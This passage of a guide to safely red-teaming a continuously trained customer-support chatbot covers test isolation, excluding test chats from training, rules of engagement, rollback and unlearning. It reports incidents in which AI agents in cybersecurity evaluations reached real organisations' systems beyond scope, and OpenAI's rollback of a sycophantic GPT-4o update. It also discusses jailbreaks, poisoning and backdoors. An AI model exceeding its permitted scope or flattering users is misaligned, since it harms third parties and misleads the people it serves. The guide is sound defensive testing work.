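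It is usually better to freeze one version of the model for the whole test, identify it in the report, and rerun the important attacks at the end, in the test environment, on a copy of the version then live. Refreshing the copy at every update would keep it current but spread the findings over dozens of versions.

The NCSC's advice to treat a retrained model as a new one applies only to the model. Many findings concern other parts of the system, such as a missing permission check in the claims database, and retraining does not fix them.

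| Finding | What it depends on | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| The database hands over a record without checking who asked | Ordinary code and permissions | Stands until someone changes them |
| One customer's cached answer reaches another | Cache settings | Stands until someone changes them |
| A hostile prompt gets past the safety filter | The filter's weights and threshold | Retest when the filter changes |
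| A jailbreak works in 6 of 20 attempts | The chatbot's weights, its prompt and the filters | Retest when any of them changes |
| 200 hostile ratings change an answer | The training method and the amount of honest feedback | The weakness probably remains, but the number needs retesting |
| An attack fails | Everything that stood in its way | Retest after any relevant change |

An update can make a previously failed attack work, and developers may miss this because they normally retest only the faults they have fixed. The testers should therefore hand over their failed attacks as well as their successful ones, in a form that a script can replay on each new version. For updates generally, the NCSC suggests running the new model alongside the old one in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and involving a person when a measure changes by more than a set amount.

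That amount has to allow for chance. Twenty attempts are enough to show that a jailbreak works, but far too few to show that it is becoming less effective. If a jailbreak worked in 6 of 20 attempts on the old version and works in 2 of 20 on the new one, it may look partly fixed. But if the two versions are equally vulnerable and eight of the forty attempts succeed in all, two or fewer of those successes will be on the new version about 12% of the time.

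### Keeping test data out of production

Test data usually gets back into production because someone cloned the live system's settings and forgot to change them. The test copy appears to work normally, but it writes its conversations to the live system's log. A nightly job collects that log into a training bucket, the cloud storage from which training runs take their data, and the live model then trains on an attack that was run only against the copy.

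The next place to look is the ratings store, followed by the search index, the shared memory and the software that counts votes for competing prompts. The copy also produces new checkpoints if its feedback loop is on. A release system that picks up the newest checkpoint from a shared folder could then give customers a model that the testers deliberately poisoned, which is worse than anything the testers could have done with ratings in production.

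Changing the addresses in the configuration is weak protection, because one missed line can leave the copy connected to production. The copy should have its own accounts and passwords, with no permission to write to any production store, so that a missed line causes an error instead of sending test data to production. It shouldn't read from production either, since a live connection would bring in fresh personal data and change the copy during the test. The engineers can export the snapshot once and load it into the copy.

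Permissions don't stop people from adding test data to a training run by mistake. An engineer who finds a folder of unusual, well-labelled conversations three months later may think it would be useful for the next run. Every test record should carry a tag that makes the training software reject it, and the owner should set a date for deleting whatever test data remains.

### When a closed environment was open

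In 2026 several organisations discovered that AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task by themselves, had reached real systems on the internet during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent searches a simulated network for a hidden piece of information. They measured the models' skill at attacking and did not test a learning chatbot, but the mistakes in setting up the environments would be easy to make with any test copy.

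Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases, involving six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three happened in or through an environment from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company knew this until the review. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

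OpenAI had used Irregular too, and on 4 August it reported the same kind of misconfiguration (OpenAI, 2026). The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model mistook the real site for part of the exercise.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its staff checked the name for overlaps when they designed the exercise but missed the domain because it was little known. The company now wants to repeat the check before each run, since people constantly register new domains. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single scenario, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's description of a different fictional scenario in each of its three cases.

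The incidents were hard to find by reading transcripts because they were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. At one in 10,000, a reviewer who read 500 complete transcripts would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. But the open connection existed before any model used it, so trying to reach an outside server from the test machines before the first run would probably have exposed it.

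Anthropic later found that its large review had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. An owner who has to work out afterwards which tests had a connection may face the same kind of search on a smaller scale, with worse records.

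Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Both conclusions imply that the owner of a test copy needs to isolate it, and can't rely on telling an agent that its environment is closed or trusting it to notice that it isn't.

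Testers sometimes leave internet access on deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute did so in an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the institute's instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they might use the internet, and it later found 19 events that went beyond the agreed scope. Its monitoring had picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's January incident, by contrast, was not discovered until at least August. Monitoring made the difference, and people are least likely to monitor an environment they believe is closed.

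Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment, which may be false. A live monitor should end any run that leaves the agreed scope.

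A support bot is much less dangerous than an agent told to attack, but its test copy can still email a real customer or file a real claim if one tool setting points to the live service. If the testers use an AI agent to attack the copy, all of Anthropic's precautions apply to that agent.

### Checks before the first attack

Someone who didn't build the copy should carry out these checks, and repeat the connection and data checks whenever the configuration changes.

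1. **Try to get out.** From every machine in the test environment, and through every tool that the bot can use, try to contact a server that the owner controls outside it. Include web requests, email and look-ups of domain names, since a firewall that stops one may pass another. Check the outside server's log as well as the error message, because a request can arrive even if the reply doesn't come back.
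2. **Follow one record to the end.** Send the copy a conversation containing a unique marker, rate an answer, and trace both records to their final store. Then search production's logs, ratings, index and training bucket for the marker. Search again after the nightly jobs have run.
3. **Try to write to production.** Use the copy's own accounts to add a harmless record to each production store. Every attempt should fail. If one succeeds, delete the record and fix the permission before going on.
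4. **Use reserved names for fictional targets.** Internet standards reserve names ending in .test, .example and .invalid, so nobody can register them as websites. Search for the bare company name too, on the day of the test, because an agent may guess a real address from it.
5. **Confirm the match.** Compare the checksums, run the statistical test, and make sure that the test can detect a copy that someone has altered on purpose.
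6. **Record the configuration.** For each run, keep the dates, the version of every part in the snapshot, the list of targets, the safeguards in force and the network rules that actually applied, which may differ from the ones that somebody intended.

A commentary in SC Media gives a good reason for the last check. If an evaluation company finds a fault in one of its environments three months later, its customers will want to know whether their tests ran there, and without such records, finding out takes an investigation. The commentary recommends a contract that requires the company to tell every customer whose tests used the faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test.

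## Testing the live model without training it

Testers can run most of the hostile conversations on the copy. They still need production to find out whether an attack that worked on the copy also works on the live bot, whether the live search index keeps customers' data separate, and how long staff take to react. If it takes 500 tries to find wording that gets past the insurer's filter, testers can make all 500 on the copy, then try the successful wording only a few times on the live bot.

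Testing guides recommend realistic conditions but give little help with choosing between production and a copy. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, calls for test environments that closely mimic deployment, with a variety of users and attackers. It leaves the requirements for a particular environment to the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may do, where and when they may do it, and under what conditions they must stop. OWASP says the agreement should also cover data handling, emergency procedures and rollback (returning the live system to an earlier state).

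OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of another guide, more specifically recommends sending attacks through the system's API, so that they pass through the production filters, and using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as production. A good copy can meet all these conditions.

OWASP also quotes the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The quoted passage calls for testers who know the subject and the social setting in which the system will run. That helps an owner hire testers, but not decide whether they should test in production or in a separate environment.

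### Accounts that training ignores

Suppose the insurer retrains its support bot every week on chats that customers have rated. The first safeguard is to give the testers accounts that nobody else uses, tag everything those accounts send, and have the training software skip it.

Anthropic has something close to this in its security bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults. Researchers must open their accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that runs the programme. They must also put their HackerOne name in a header, a labelled line that software sends with a request. Anthropic uses the address and header to investigate and confirm reports, and its rules of May 2026 don't mention training. But the same two labels would also work to exclude testers' chats from training. Having both is useful because the account still identifies a chat if a tester forgets the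 header, and the header identifies it if a tester breaks into a second test account.

Tags get lost when software or staff make new records from old ones. A nightly job might summarize each chat in two sentences and save only the summary and the rating. An engineer might copy forty unusual conversations into a spreadsheet for a meeting, and somebody might later add the spreadsheet to the training data. A count of thumbs-down ratings by topic has no place for a tag. If the bot finds a tester's ticket in the shared index and quotes it to a customer, the customer's chat has no tag either, so the tester's words can go into training.

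The best place to exclude test conversations is therefore the last step before training, when a program assembles the training set. Every summary or copy should carry the ID of the original conversation. The program should then drop any record that traces back to a test account, and any record without an ID.

Only the logging and training software should read the tag. If the load balancer or safety filter can also read it, tagged requests may get different treatment, and the testers will no longer be attacking the system that customers use.

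The owner should test the exclusion before relying on it. A tester sends some harmless chats from the test accounts and rates them, since this bot would ignore unrated chats even if the exclusion failed. A colleague does the same from an ordinary account. The engineers then assemble a training set, without training on it, and search it for both groups of chats. It should contain the colleague's chats but not the tester's. If it seems to contain neither, the check is inconclusive, because the search may be broken. The engineers should delete both groups of chats before the real training run.

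The check needs more chats if the pipeline trains on a sample. Suppose it picks 5% of rated chats at random. Even with no exclusion at all, 20 test chats would all stay out of the training set

0.95^20 = 36%

of the time. With 60 test chats, that falls to about 5%.

### Pausing updates

The owner can also stop updating the bot until the test is over. The testers then have a fixed target, and nothing they type can reach the weights during the pause. The pause also gives the engineers more time to remove test data from the logs. But the bot keeps logging chats, and the next training run will use everything logged since the pause began, including any of the testers' chats that nobody has removed.

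Users miss out on improvements while training is paused. The insurer's bot would skip two updates in a two-week pause, which most customers won't notice, but a product that updates every few hours would skip dozens. A bank can't reasonably freeze its fraud model for a twelve-week test while real criminals change their methods. In such cases, the owner can still release urgent fixes during the pause, as long as engineers train them on data from before the test.

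Pausing training also leaves the faster feedback paths running, so the engineers have to deal separately with caches, shared memories and any software that picks prompts by rating.

### Ratings, memory and volume

The testers shouldn't rate the bot's answers to attacks. Removing the rating buttons from their accounts is safer than relying on them to remember this, especially if an AI agent does some of the testing, since it may click any button on the page. If the bot trains only on rated chats, this is a strong second barrier, because a test chat enters the training data only if the exclusion fails and the chat has a rating.

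However, the rating doesn't have to come from the tester. The operator may use a second model to score unrated chats, or count a problem as solved if the customer doesn't come back. Testers often abandon chats, so the operator could wrongly count many of their test problems as solved.

The test accounts also need their own memory and their own section of the search index, so that hidden instructions in a tester's document can't reach a customer. The drawback is that this section is nearly empty, like the index of a new copy. Testers can still use it to check whether one invented customer can read another's tickets. In its rules for security testing of its online services, Microsoft encourages people to create test accounts or trial tenants (separate areas for individual customers) for this kind of check.

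OWASP recommends that testers bypass the chatbot and query the real index directly with different users' credentials, to check that each user gets only the passages they are allowed to see. The index fails the test if it returns a forbidden passage, even if the chatbot would not have repeated it. These queries add nothing to the index, so they are suitable for a live test, though the results should show passage numbers instead of customers' text. OWASP also suggests checking that deleting a document removes it from the index and from any cache. The engineers can try this with a harmless document before the first attack, since they will have to empty the test section afterwards.

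A cap on volume limits the damage if the other safeguards fail. It should apply to each attack separately, because the poisoning experiments needed many examples of the same lesson. Rewordings should count as the same attack, or a script could get round the cap by changing a word each time.

Twenty attempts per attack is a reasonable cap. In its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts a report of outside text hijacking a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. With 20 attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 70% will reach that mark about 98% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% only about 5% of the time. An attack that works one time in fifty will fail all 20 attempts about 67% of the time, so the testers should look for such rare faults on the copy, where they can make more attempts.

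Twenty examples is also well below the number that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5, though it would have been enough to plant one in Sun and colleagues' much smaller coding assistant.

### When to start and who can stop the test

A good time to start is just after the cut-off for training data, so that the engineers have several days to remove the test records before the next one. The cut-off may not fall on the same day as the release. Suppose the insurer stops collecting data each Wednesday night and releases the resulting version the following Monday. If a test begins on Tuesday, just after a release, the engineers have only until Wednesday night to remove Tuesday's chats.

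Some signals also arrive late. If a satisfaction survey goes out three days after each chat, a reply could create a new record of a test conversation after the engineers have deleted it. The owner should switch the survey off for the test accounts. On a system that updates every few hours, the gap between updates is too short to be useful, so the owner has to exclude the test data from training or pause the updates.

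One named person should have the authority to halt the test, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person needs to be able to disable the test accounts and hold the next training run. Reaching somebody at a weekend might take about an hour, and in that time a script that sends a prompt every two seconds would send 1,800. The software should therefore enforce the cap on prompts automatically.

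The usual conditions for stopping a test, such as errors or a slow service, will rarely catch a learning problem. The agreement should also require the test to stop if an untagged test record appears in a training store, a tester's text appears in a customer's answer, or an unscheduled update occurs.

The cloud provider can also stop the test. Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt any attack on its services, even one that is part of a valid test. If the testers are blocked, they should find out who blocked them before crediting the insurer's defenders.

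### What an excluded test can't show

If the exclusion works, the live test can't show whether hostile feedback would change the bot. The testers could submit 200 false ratings and find the bot's answers unchanged a month later, but this would show only that the exclusion had worked. Turning off the exclusion would mean trying to poison a product that customers are using, so the testers should run that experiment on a copy with its learning loop on.

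OWASP also separates the two kinds of test. It puts detecting lasting changes from poisoning under performance validation, in which engineers run the model on a set of inputs and compare its outputs with the intended ones. It lists simulated attacks on the model under a different heading. OWASP's AI Testing Guide also has separate tests for runtime model poisoning and fine-tuning poisoning.

The live test can still supply realistic numbers for the experiment on the copy. Using excluded accounts and harmless chats, the testers can find out how many ratings the live system accepts from one account in an hour, and whether it accepts a rating from someone who hasn't logged in or for another person's chat. If one account can submit 300 ratings an hour, the engineers should try batches of that size on the copy. OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that continuous training puts some of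 the training data in the live environment, where it also needs protection; a rating button with no limits gives users a way to write to that data.

The engineers can also run the pipeline's filters on the chats excluded from training. If the filters keep 45 of 50 successful jailbreaks, the engineers should assume in the experiment on the copy that a real attacker's chats would pass the filters.

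### Covert tests

Tags cause trouble in a covert test, where the defenders aren't supposed to know that a test is under way. If every hostile request has a header with the testers' name, the first analyst who opens an alert will see that it is an exercise. The staff's response then no longer shows the owner how they would handle a real attack.

The control team can solve this by removing the label from the traffic. The test accounts look like ordinary customers, and the team keeps a private list of them. An engineer on the team adds the list to the program that assembles the training set so that it excludes those accounts. Other engineers might notice a dozen new entries, so the program can store codes calculated from the account numbers with a secret key. The engineer can also mix these codes with those for the staff and demonstration accounts that training already excludes.

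This is more fragile than an open tag because only the account number identifies a test chat. Many pipelines remove account numbers to protect customers' privacy, which makes test chats indistinguishable from the rest. The control team should find out where this happens and apply the list before that step.

The defenders may also cause a model to be trained on the test prompts. An analyst who spots the attack may send the prompts to the people who retrain the safety filter, as they should in a real attack. The control team can delay the filter's next update, or the control team's engineer can quietly remove the prompts. After the test, the owner can decide whether they would make good training examples.

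After every breach by Microsoft's own red team, the attackers, the defenders and the teams that run the services fully disclose to each other what they did and saw. For a learning system, that is a good time to publish the exclusion list within the company and ask the defenders what they copied and where they put it.

### Sample rules of engagement

These rules are for an open test of the insurer's bot, so the staff know the test is happening. Each week's training data ends at midnight on Sunday, training runs on Monday night, and the new version goes live early on Tuesday.

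| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Target and dates | The testers attack the live bot through the public chat page from 09:00 on Tuesday to 17:00 on Thursday. |
| Permitted attacks | Testers may try jailbreaks, attempts to extract the bot's hidden instructions, attempts to read one invented customer's records from another's account, and hidden instructions in files that they upload to the test section of the index. They may also test the limits on ratings. |
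| Forbidden attacks | Testers may not try to poison the live bot, seek real customers' records, upload to the shared index, overload the service or trick staff. |
| Number of prompts | Testers may try 40 attacks, with up to 20 attempts at each, so 800 prompts in all. They send no more than one every ten seconds. Rewordings count as the same attack. |
| Accounts | The testers use six accounts, each with an invented customer and separate memory. The software tags every request. Five accounts lose their rating buttons after the exclusion check. The sixth may submit up to 100 ratings, all on harmless chats. |
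| Exclusion check | In the week before the test, a tester rates ten harmless chats from each test account, and a colleague rates ten from an ordinary account. A trial training set must contain the colleague's ten and none of the other sixty. The engineers then delete all seventy. If the check fails, the test does not start. |
| Stop conditions | Testers stop if they see a real person's data, if a tester's text appears in a customer's answer, if an engineer finds an untagged test record in a training store, if the bot's version changes unexpectedly, or if errors on the chat page double. |
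| Who can stop it | The head of customer operations or a named deputy can disable the accounts and hold Monday's training run. One of them is on call throughout. |
| Records | For every prompt, the testers record the time, account, conversation ID, model version, attack, full prompt and full answer, and any rating or upload. They hand over the log each evening and their scripts at the end. |
| Before the next update | On Friday the engineers remove the test records. Monday's training run waits until the head of customer operations has written confirmation that the new training set contains none. |

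About ten of the 40 attacks should be ones that failed on the copy. Otherwise, the testers would not find out whether the copy was harder to attack than the live bot.

The insurer should adjust the numbers to its traffic. A bot with 2,000 ratings a month gets about 500 a week. If each of the 800 prompts started a new chat, the exclusion failed, and software scored every test chat, that week's training set would contain 800 test chats and only about 500 customer chats. This is unlikely, but the possibility justifies a second search for test records on Friday.

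If a real customer's details appear, the testers should report them at once and delete their own copies. The log for that prompt should keep the conversation ID and leave the details out.

### What public testing rules leave out

The rules AI companies already publish for outside testers do a good job of protecting other users from disruption and snooping. OpenAI's security bug bounty, for instance, requires researchers to use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises otherwise, and to stop testing if a fault exposes someone else's data. SecurityWeek reports that the company's newer safety programme follows the same rules with some additions.

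Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is a separate scheme that pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Accepted researchers get a model alias, a special name that lets them reach Anthropic's most advanced model with the same filters as the live version. They may use the alias only for authorised red teaming.

| Rules | Protection for other users | Jailbreaks | Learning from test traffic |
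|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security bounty | No disruption of any customer's experience and no attacks on other people's accounts | Out of scope | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Testing through a separate alias | The purpose of the programme | Anthropic may use submitted data for model development indefinitely |
| OpenAI, security bounty | No harm to user experience and no use of others' data | Out of scope; researchers report them on a separate form | Not mentioned for test prompts; OpenAI may use reports to improve the model |
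| Microsoft, online services | No adverse effect on the service for other users | Encouraged, within the tester's own tenant | Not mentioned |

A researcher could follow the OpenAI rules closely and still send misleading data to a model by opening one ChatGPT account, disrupting nothing, seeing nobody else's data, and giving a thumbs-down to 200 correct refusals. Two hundred ratings may make no difference to a product of that size, but the researcher would have no way of knowing. If they did make a difference, the ban on harming user experience might apply.

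Some of the rules incidentally limit the risk of training the live model, because they roughly cap how often testers repeat an attack. Anthropic tells researchers not to exploit a fault beyond the minimum needed to prove it, and Microsoft forbids going further than an initial proof of concept. OpenAI's 50% rule for agent hijacking has the opposite effect, since testers must repeat an attack to show that it works half the time.

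Anthropic's alias scheme is more open about learning. Participants should assume that Anthropic will learn from whatever they send. This is probably less risky than accidental learning, because traffic through the alias is easy to recognise as an attack. A correctly labelled jailbreak can help engineers train a better filter.

An owner who invites outside researchers can keep most of their testing from training the model by requiring them to use only accounts that the company excludes from training and not to rate answers to attacks.

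A company that rents a model and a cloud service also has to check who can authorise the test. Since June 2017, Microsoft has not required advance approval for penetration tests of its cloud platform, Azure, but outside testers need explicit written permission from whoever owns the resources. Anthropic's usage policy allows security testing that the system's owner has authorised. The insurer can clearly authorise attacks on its own website and claims database, but perhaps not jailbreaks of another company's model, so it also needs the provider's written agreement.

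## Checking whether the test changed the model, and undoing it

Excluding the testers' accounts and capping their attempts makes it unlikely that a live test will change the model, but either safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. To find out whether the model changed, the owner needs to record its answers before the first attack and compare them with later ones.

### Measuring before and after

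The engineers write a fixed set of questions and save the bot's answers. Some questions should cover subjects that the testers will attack, such as a spouse's claim history, and others should be ordinary, such as how to report a burst pipe. The engineers repeat all the questions after the first update that could contain test data and after the next two or three updates, because a late survey reply or a forgotten copy of the logs can reach training weeks after the test.

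The engineers should send the questions from accounts whose data isn't used for training. They should also turn the cache off, or they may collect the same stored answer four hundred times. They should keep the checkpoint from before the test so that, if the testers improvise an attack that the questions don't cover, they can ask the old model new questions.

Suppose the bot answers a certain kind of request badly with probability *p*₁ before the test and *p*₂ after it. To detect the change at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of answers needed each time is roughly

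*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With 80% power, the comparison will catch a real change of that size four times in five. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the engineers need about 435 answers before the test and 435 after it. A rise from 5% to 20% takes only about 76 each time, but a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. Fifty answers each time would usually catch a jump from 5% to 30% but miss one from 5% to 10%.

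Even if all 300 answers in a test are good, the true rate of bad answers could still be about 1%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 (0.99^300). On a bot that gets 10,000 such requests a month, a 1% rate would mean about 100 bad answers a month.

The engineers should check the number of bad answers to each question as well as the total, because a narrow change may barely affect the total. If they ask 87 questions five times each, one question could go from always right to always wrong and add only five bad answers out of 435. But if they test 40 subjects separately, they have to divide the significance level by 40 to keep false alarms rare. They then need about 920 answers per subject each time they run the test to detect a rise in bad answers from 5% to 10%.

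Hillel and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the open-ended answers in their experiments, reviewed most of a trial batch by hand, and improved its instructions where its marks looked inconsistent. An owner who also uses a model to mark answers should mix the old and new ones, hide the dates, and have them all marked in one go. Otherwise, an update to the marking model could look like a change in the bot.

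### Why benchmark scores are a poor alarm

The general benchmarks that the engineers already run on every new version can't replace these checks, because they can miss a narrow change. In *LLM Hypnosis*, false claims took hold while the model's general knowledge score hardly moved. If 2 questions in a benchmark of 1,000 concern other people's records, getting both wrong lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points, well within the chance error of about 1.5 points for a model that scores 63%.

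Counts from the training data can give an earlier warning. NCSC suggests recording summary statistics for each dataset, such as the number of examples with each label. If thumbs-down ratings on refusals triple in the week of the test, an engineer can see the increase before the training run and find out which accounts submitted the ratings.

### Finding out what caused a change

A significant rise in bad answers shows only that the bot changed. The same update included a week of customers' chats and perhaps a new system prompt, either of which could have made the bot laxer.

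Comparing the subjects the testers attacked with similar ones they left alone can hint at whether the test changed the model. If bad answers rise from 5% to 10% on claim histories, which the testers attacked, and from 5% to 9% on policy documents, which they didn't, the update has probably made the bot laxer in general. This isn't proof, because a habit the bot learned from the attacks on claim histories could have spread to policy documents.

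If the engineers kept the exact data that went into the update, they should then search it for test records and anything made from them. If it contains neither, the test didn't reach the weights through that data.

If test records did get into the training data, engineers can train a second model to check whether those records changed the first. They go back to the checkpoint from before the update and repeat the training with the same settings and data, minus the test records. Then they put the same questions to both models and compare the answers.

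| Before the test | Live model after the update | Comparison model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% bad | 10% bad | 5% bad | The test data caused the rise |
| 5% bad | 10% bad | 10% bad | Something else in the update caused it |
| 5% bad | 5% bad | 5% bad | The test data had no effect large enough to detect |
| 5% bad | 5% bad | 1% bad | The update would have improved the bot, and the test data prevented it |

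The case in the last row is easy to miss because comparing the model before and after the test shows no change. An owner who finds test records in the training data therefore has a reason to train a comparison model even if the live bot seems fine.

Training is partly random, so one comparison model may not be enough. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right comparison is with the whole range of models that retraining could produce. Three runs with the test data and three without would give a rough idea of that range.

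The engineers should make this comparison at the first update that contains test data. After that, customers talk to the altered model, and their chats and ratings enter the next update. By the fourth update, the testers' influence may have spread to customers' records, and leaving out the testers' own records won't remove it.

A company that rents its model can't train a comparison model. If it uses a date-stamped version that the provider hasn't changed, any difference in behavior after the test probably comes from the company's own prompt, filters, memory or index, which it can restore one at a time.

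### Deleting records and clearing stores

The easiest repair is to delete the test records before the model trains on them. This takes an engineer a few hours, and delays the training run if the search isn't finished in time. The engineers also have to search other datasets for the records. The NCSC notes that more than one model can use the same dataset, so the same chats may be queued for training the chatbot, the reward model and the safety filter.

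They should keep one sealed copy of the test log outside every training store. Without it, they can't recognise a stray copy later or build a comparison model. For records in general, the NCSC advises owners to consider how long they may need to explain or defend what a system did, and whether they would need the logs, weights or training data to do so.

Next, the engineers delete the testers' entries from shared memories, caches and the search index, along with anything the software made from them, such as a summary or a cached answer. Restoring the whole index from a backup is quicker, but it also deletes every ticket that customers have sent since the backup was made. Afterwards, someone uses an unrelated account to ask the model about the testers' markers and check whether any remain.

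### Rolling back

If the weights have changed, the owner can restore the checkpoint saved before the test. This is fast when the old version is ready to serve, and nobody has to understand what the model learned.

Restoring an earlier version of the chatbot can fail if the test records stay in the training store. Suppose the insurer restores last month's chatbot on a Tuesday, and the following Monday's training run collects every rated chat from the past six weeks. That includes the testers' chats, so the bad behaviour can come back. It can also come back if the engineers restore the chatbot but not the reward model, because a reward model that learned from the testers' ratings will push the restored chatbot in the same direction. The engineers should therefore stop training, delete the test records, restore every part that learned from them, and only then start training again.

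A rollback also discards good updates. If Cursor still released a version of Composer every five hours and found a fault after a week, going back would discard about 33 versions, some of which might contain fixes for other faults. Cursor also couldn't easily train the restored model on the past week's data because, according to Jackson and colleagues, learning from another version's data is harder and increases the risk of overdoing a behaviour that has stopped helping. The insurer, which updates weekly, might lose four versions.

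### OpenAI's rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of the GPT‑4o update that made ChatGPT too flattering is the best-documented case of an operator reversing a change that user ratings helped cause. The update was not a penetration test, and OpenAI describes no attack. OpenAI published a short account on 29 April 2025, according to its community forum, and a longer one on 2 May.

The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the added reward signal from users' ratings could have made the model more sycophantic. Training balances several reward signals, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated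 the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before the release, the automatic tests generally looked good, and the few users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped to train the update, so it was a poor way to find out whether those ratings were teaching the model something bad.

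OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

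Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates.

An insurer could make its repairs in the same order, first changing the prompt or tightening a filter, which can protect customers within the hour while engineers prepare the rollback. But it can't count on customers to report a problem. The flattery was broad enough for users to notice over a weekend, while a bot that had become slightly more willing to read out claim histories might go on for months without a complaint.

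### Retraining from cleaned data

Retraining keeps the good updates that a rollback would lose. Engineers return to the last checkpoint from before the test, remove the test records from the data collected since then, and rerun the updates on the remaining data.

This is far cheaper than training a model from the beginning, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). The test can only have affected later updates, so a bot with weekly updates and a month-old fault needs four fine-tuning runs. The engineers should also check customers' chats from that month, since some may contain bad answers that the altered bot gave and customers approved.

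Retraining undoes the damage only if nearly all the harmful records are removed first. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the damage. At those rates, a set of 100,000 examples would still contain 200 bad ones, more than the 50 to 90 that planted a backdoor in GPT‑3.5. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) also warns that unidentified poison puts the trigger back into the retrained model.

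After a penetration test, the owner can use the testers' log, which should list every prompt, rating and upload, to find and remove the poisoned data. A defender has no such log after a real attack and may never find all of it. The log needs to be complete, because a tester who forgot to record one automated script could leave thousands of examples in the data.

### Trying to remove what the model learned

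Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model without retraining it, usually to save computation. It belongs last on the list because it is the least reliable repair.

The strict definition takes a retrained model as the standard. Let *R* be any set of possible models. Unlearning succeeds, for small numbers *ε* and *δ*, if

P(repaired model is in *R*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(retrained model is in *R*) + *δ*

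and if the same holds with the two models swapped. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, neither probability can be more than about 10.5% larger than the other. Engineers can't calculate these probabilities for a large chatbot, so they have to compare the two models' answers.

Triantafillou and colleagues would call this "untraining" because it removes only the influence of particular examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. If the bot leaked claim histories in 5% of attempts before the penetration test and 10% after it, undoing the test should bring the leak rate back to 5%. The remaining 5% is the weakness the testers were looking for, and fixing it is a separate job.

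*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The researchers gave each method all the poisoned examples, as an owner with a complete test log could. None of the methods could undo every kind of poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computation, and success varied with the task. The researchers concluded that the methods were not yet "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining.

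One of their tests looked for traces of training that don't show in a model's answers. They added faint random noise to some training examples and recorded it. After unlearning, they measured how closely the model's sensitivity to small changes in each example matched the recorded noise. For a model that had never trained on the noise, the matches should average zero. A higher average meant that some influence remained.

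Results are better for image models. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a planted trigger when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster improved that method, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also reports that its method beat the alternatives at correcting poisoned image models with 10% of the bad data identified. An image classifier with a visible trigger is a much simpler case than a chatbot that has become a little too willing to help, so we can't infer much about the insurer's bot from these results.

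A language model can stop giving an answer and still retain the information behind it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that many methods described as unlearning only stop a model from giving certain answers to certain prompts. Rewording the question or asking in another language often brings the answer back. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* likewise warns that the standard benchmarks can give a false sense of progress. A test for leaks is also not enough on its own, because a bot that refuses every question about claims would pass it but be useless to customers.

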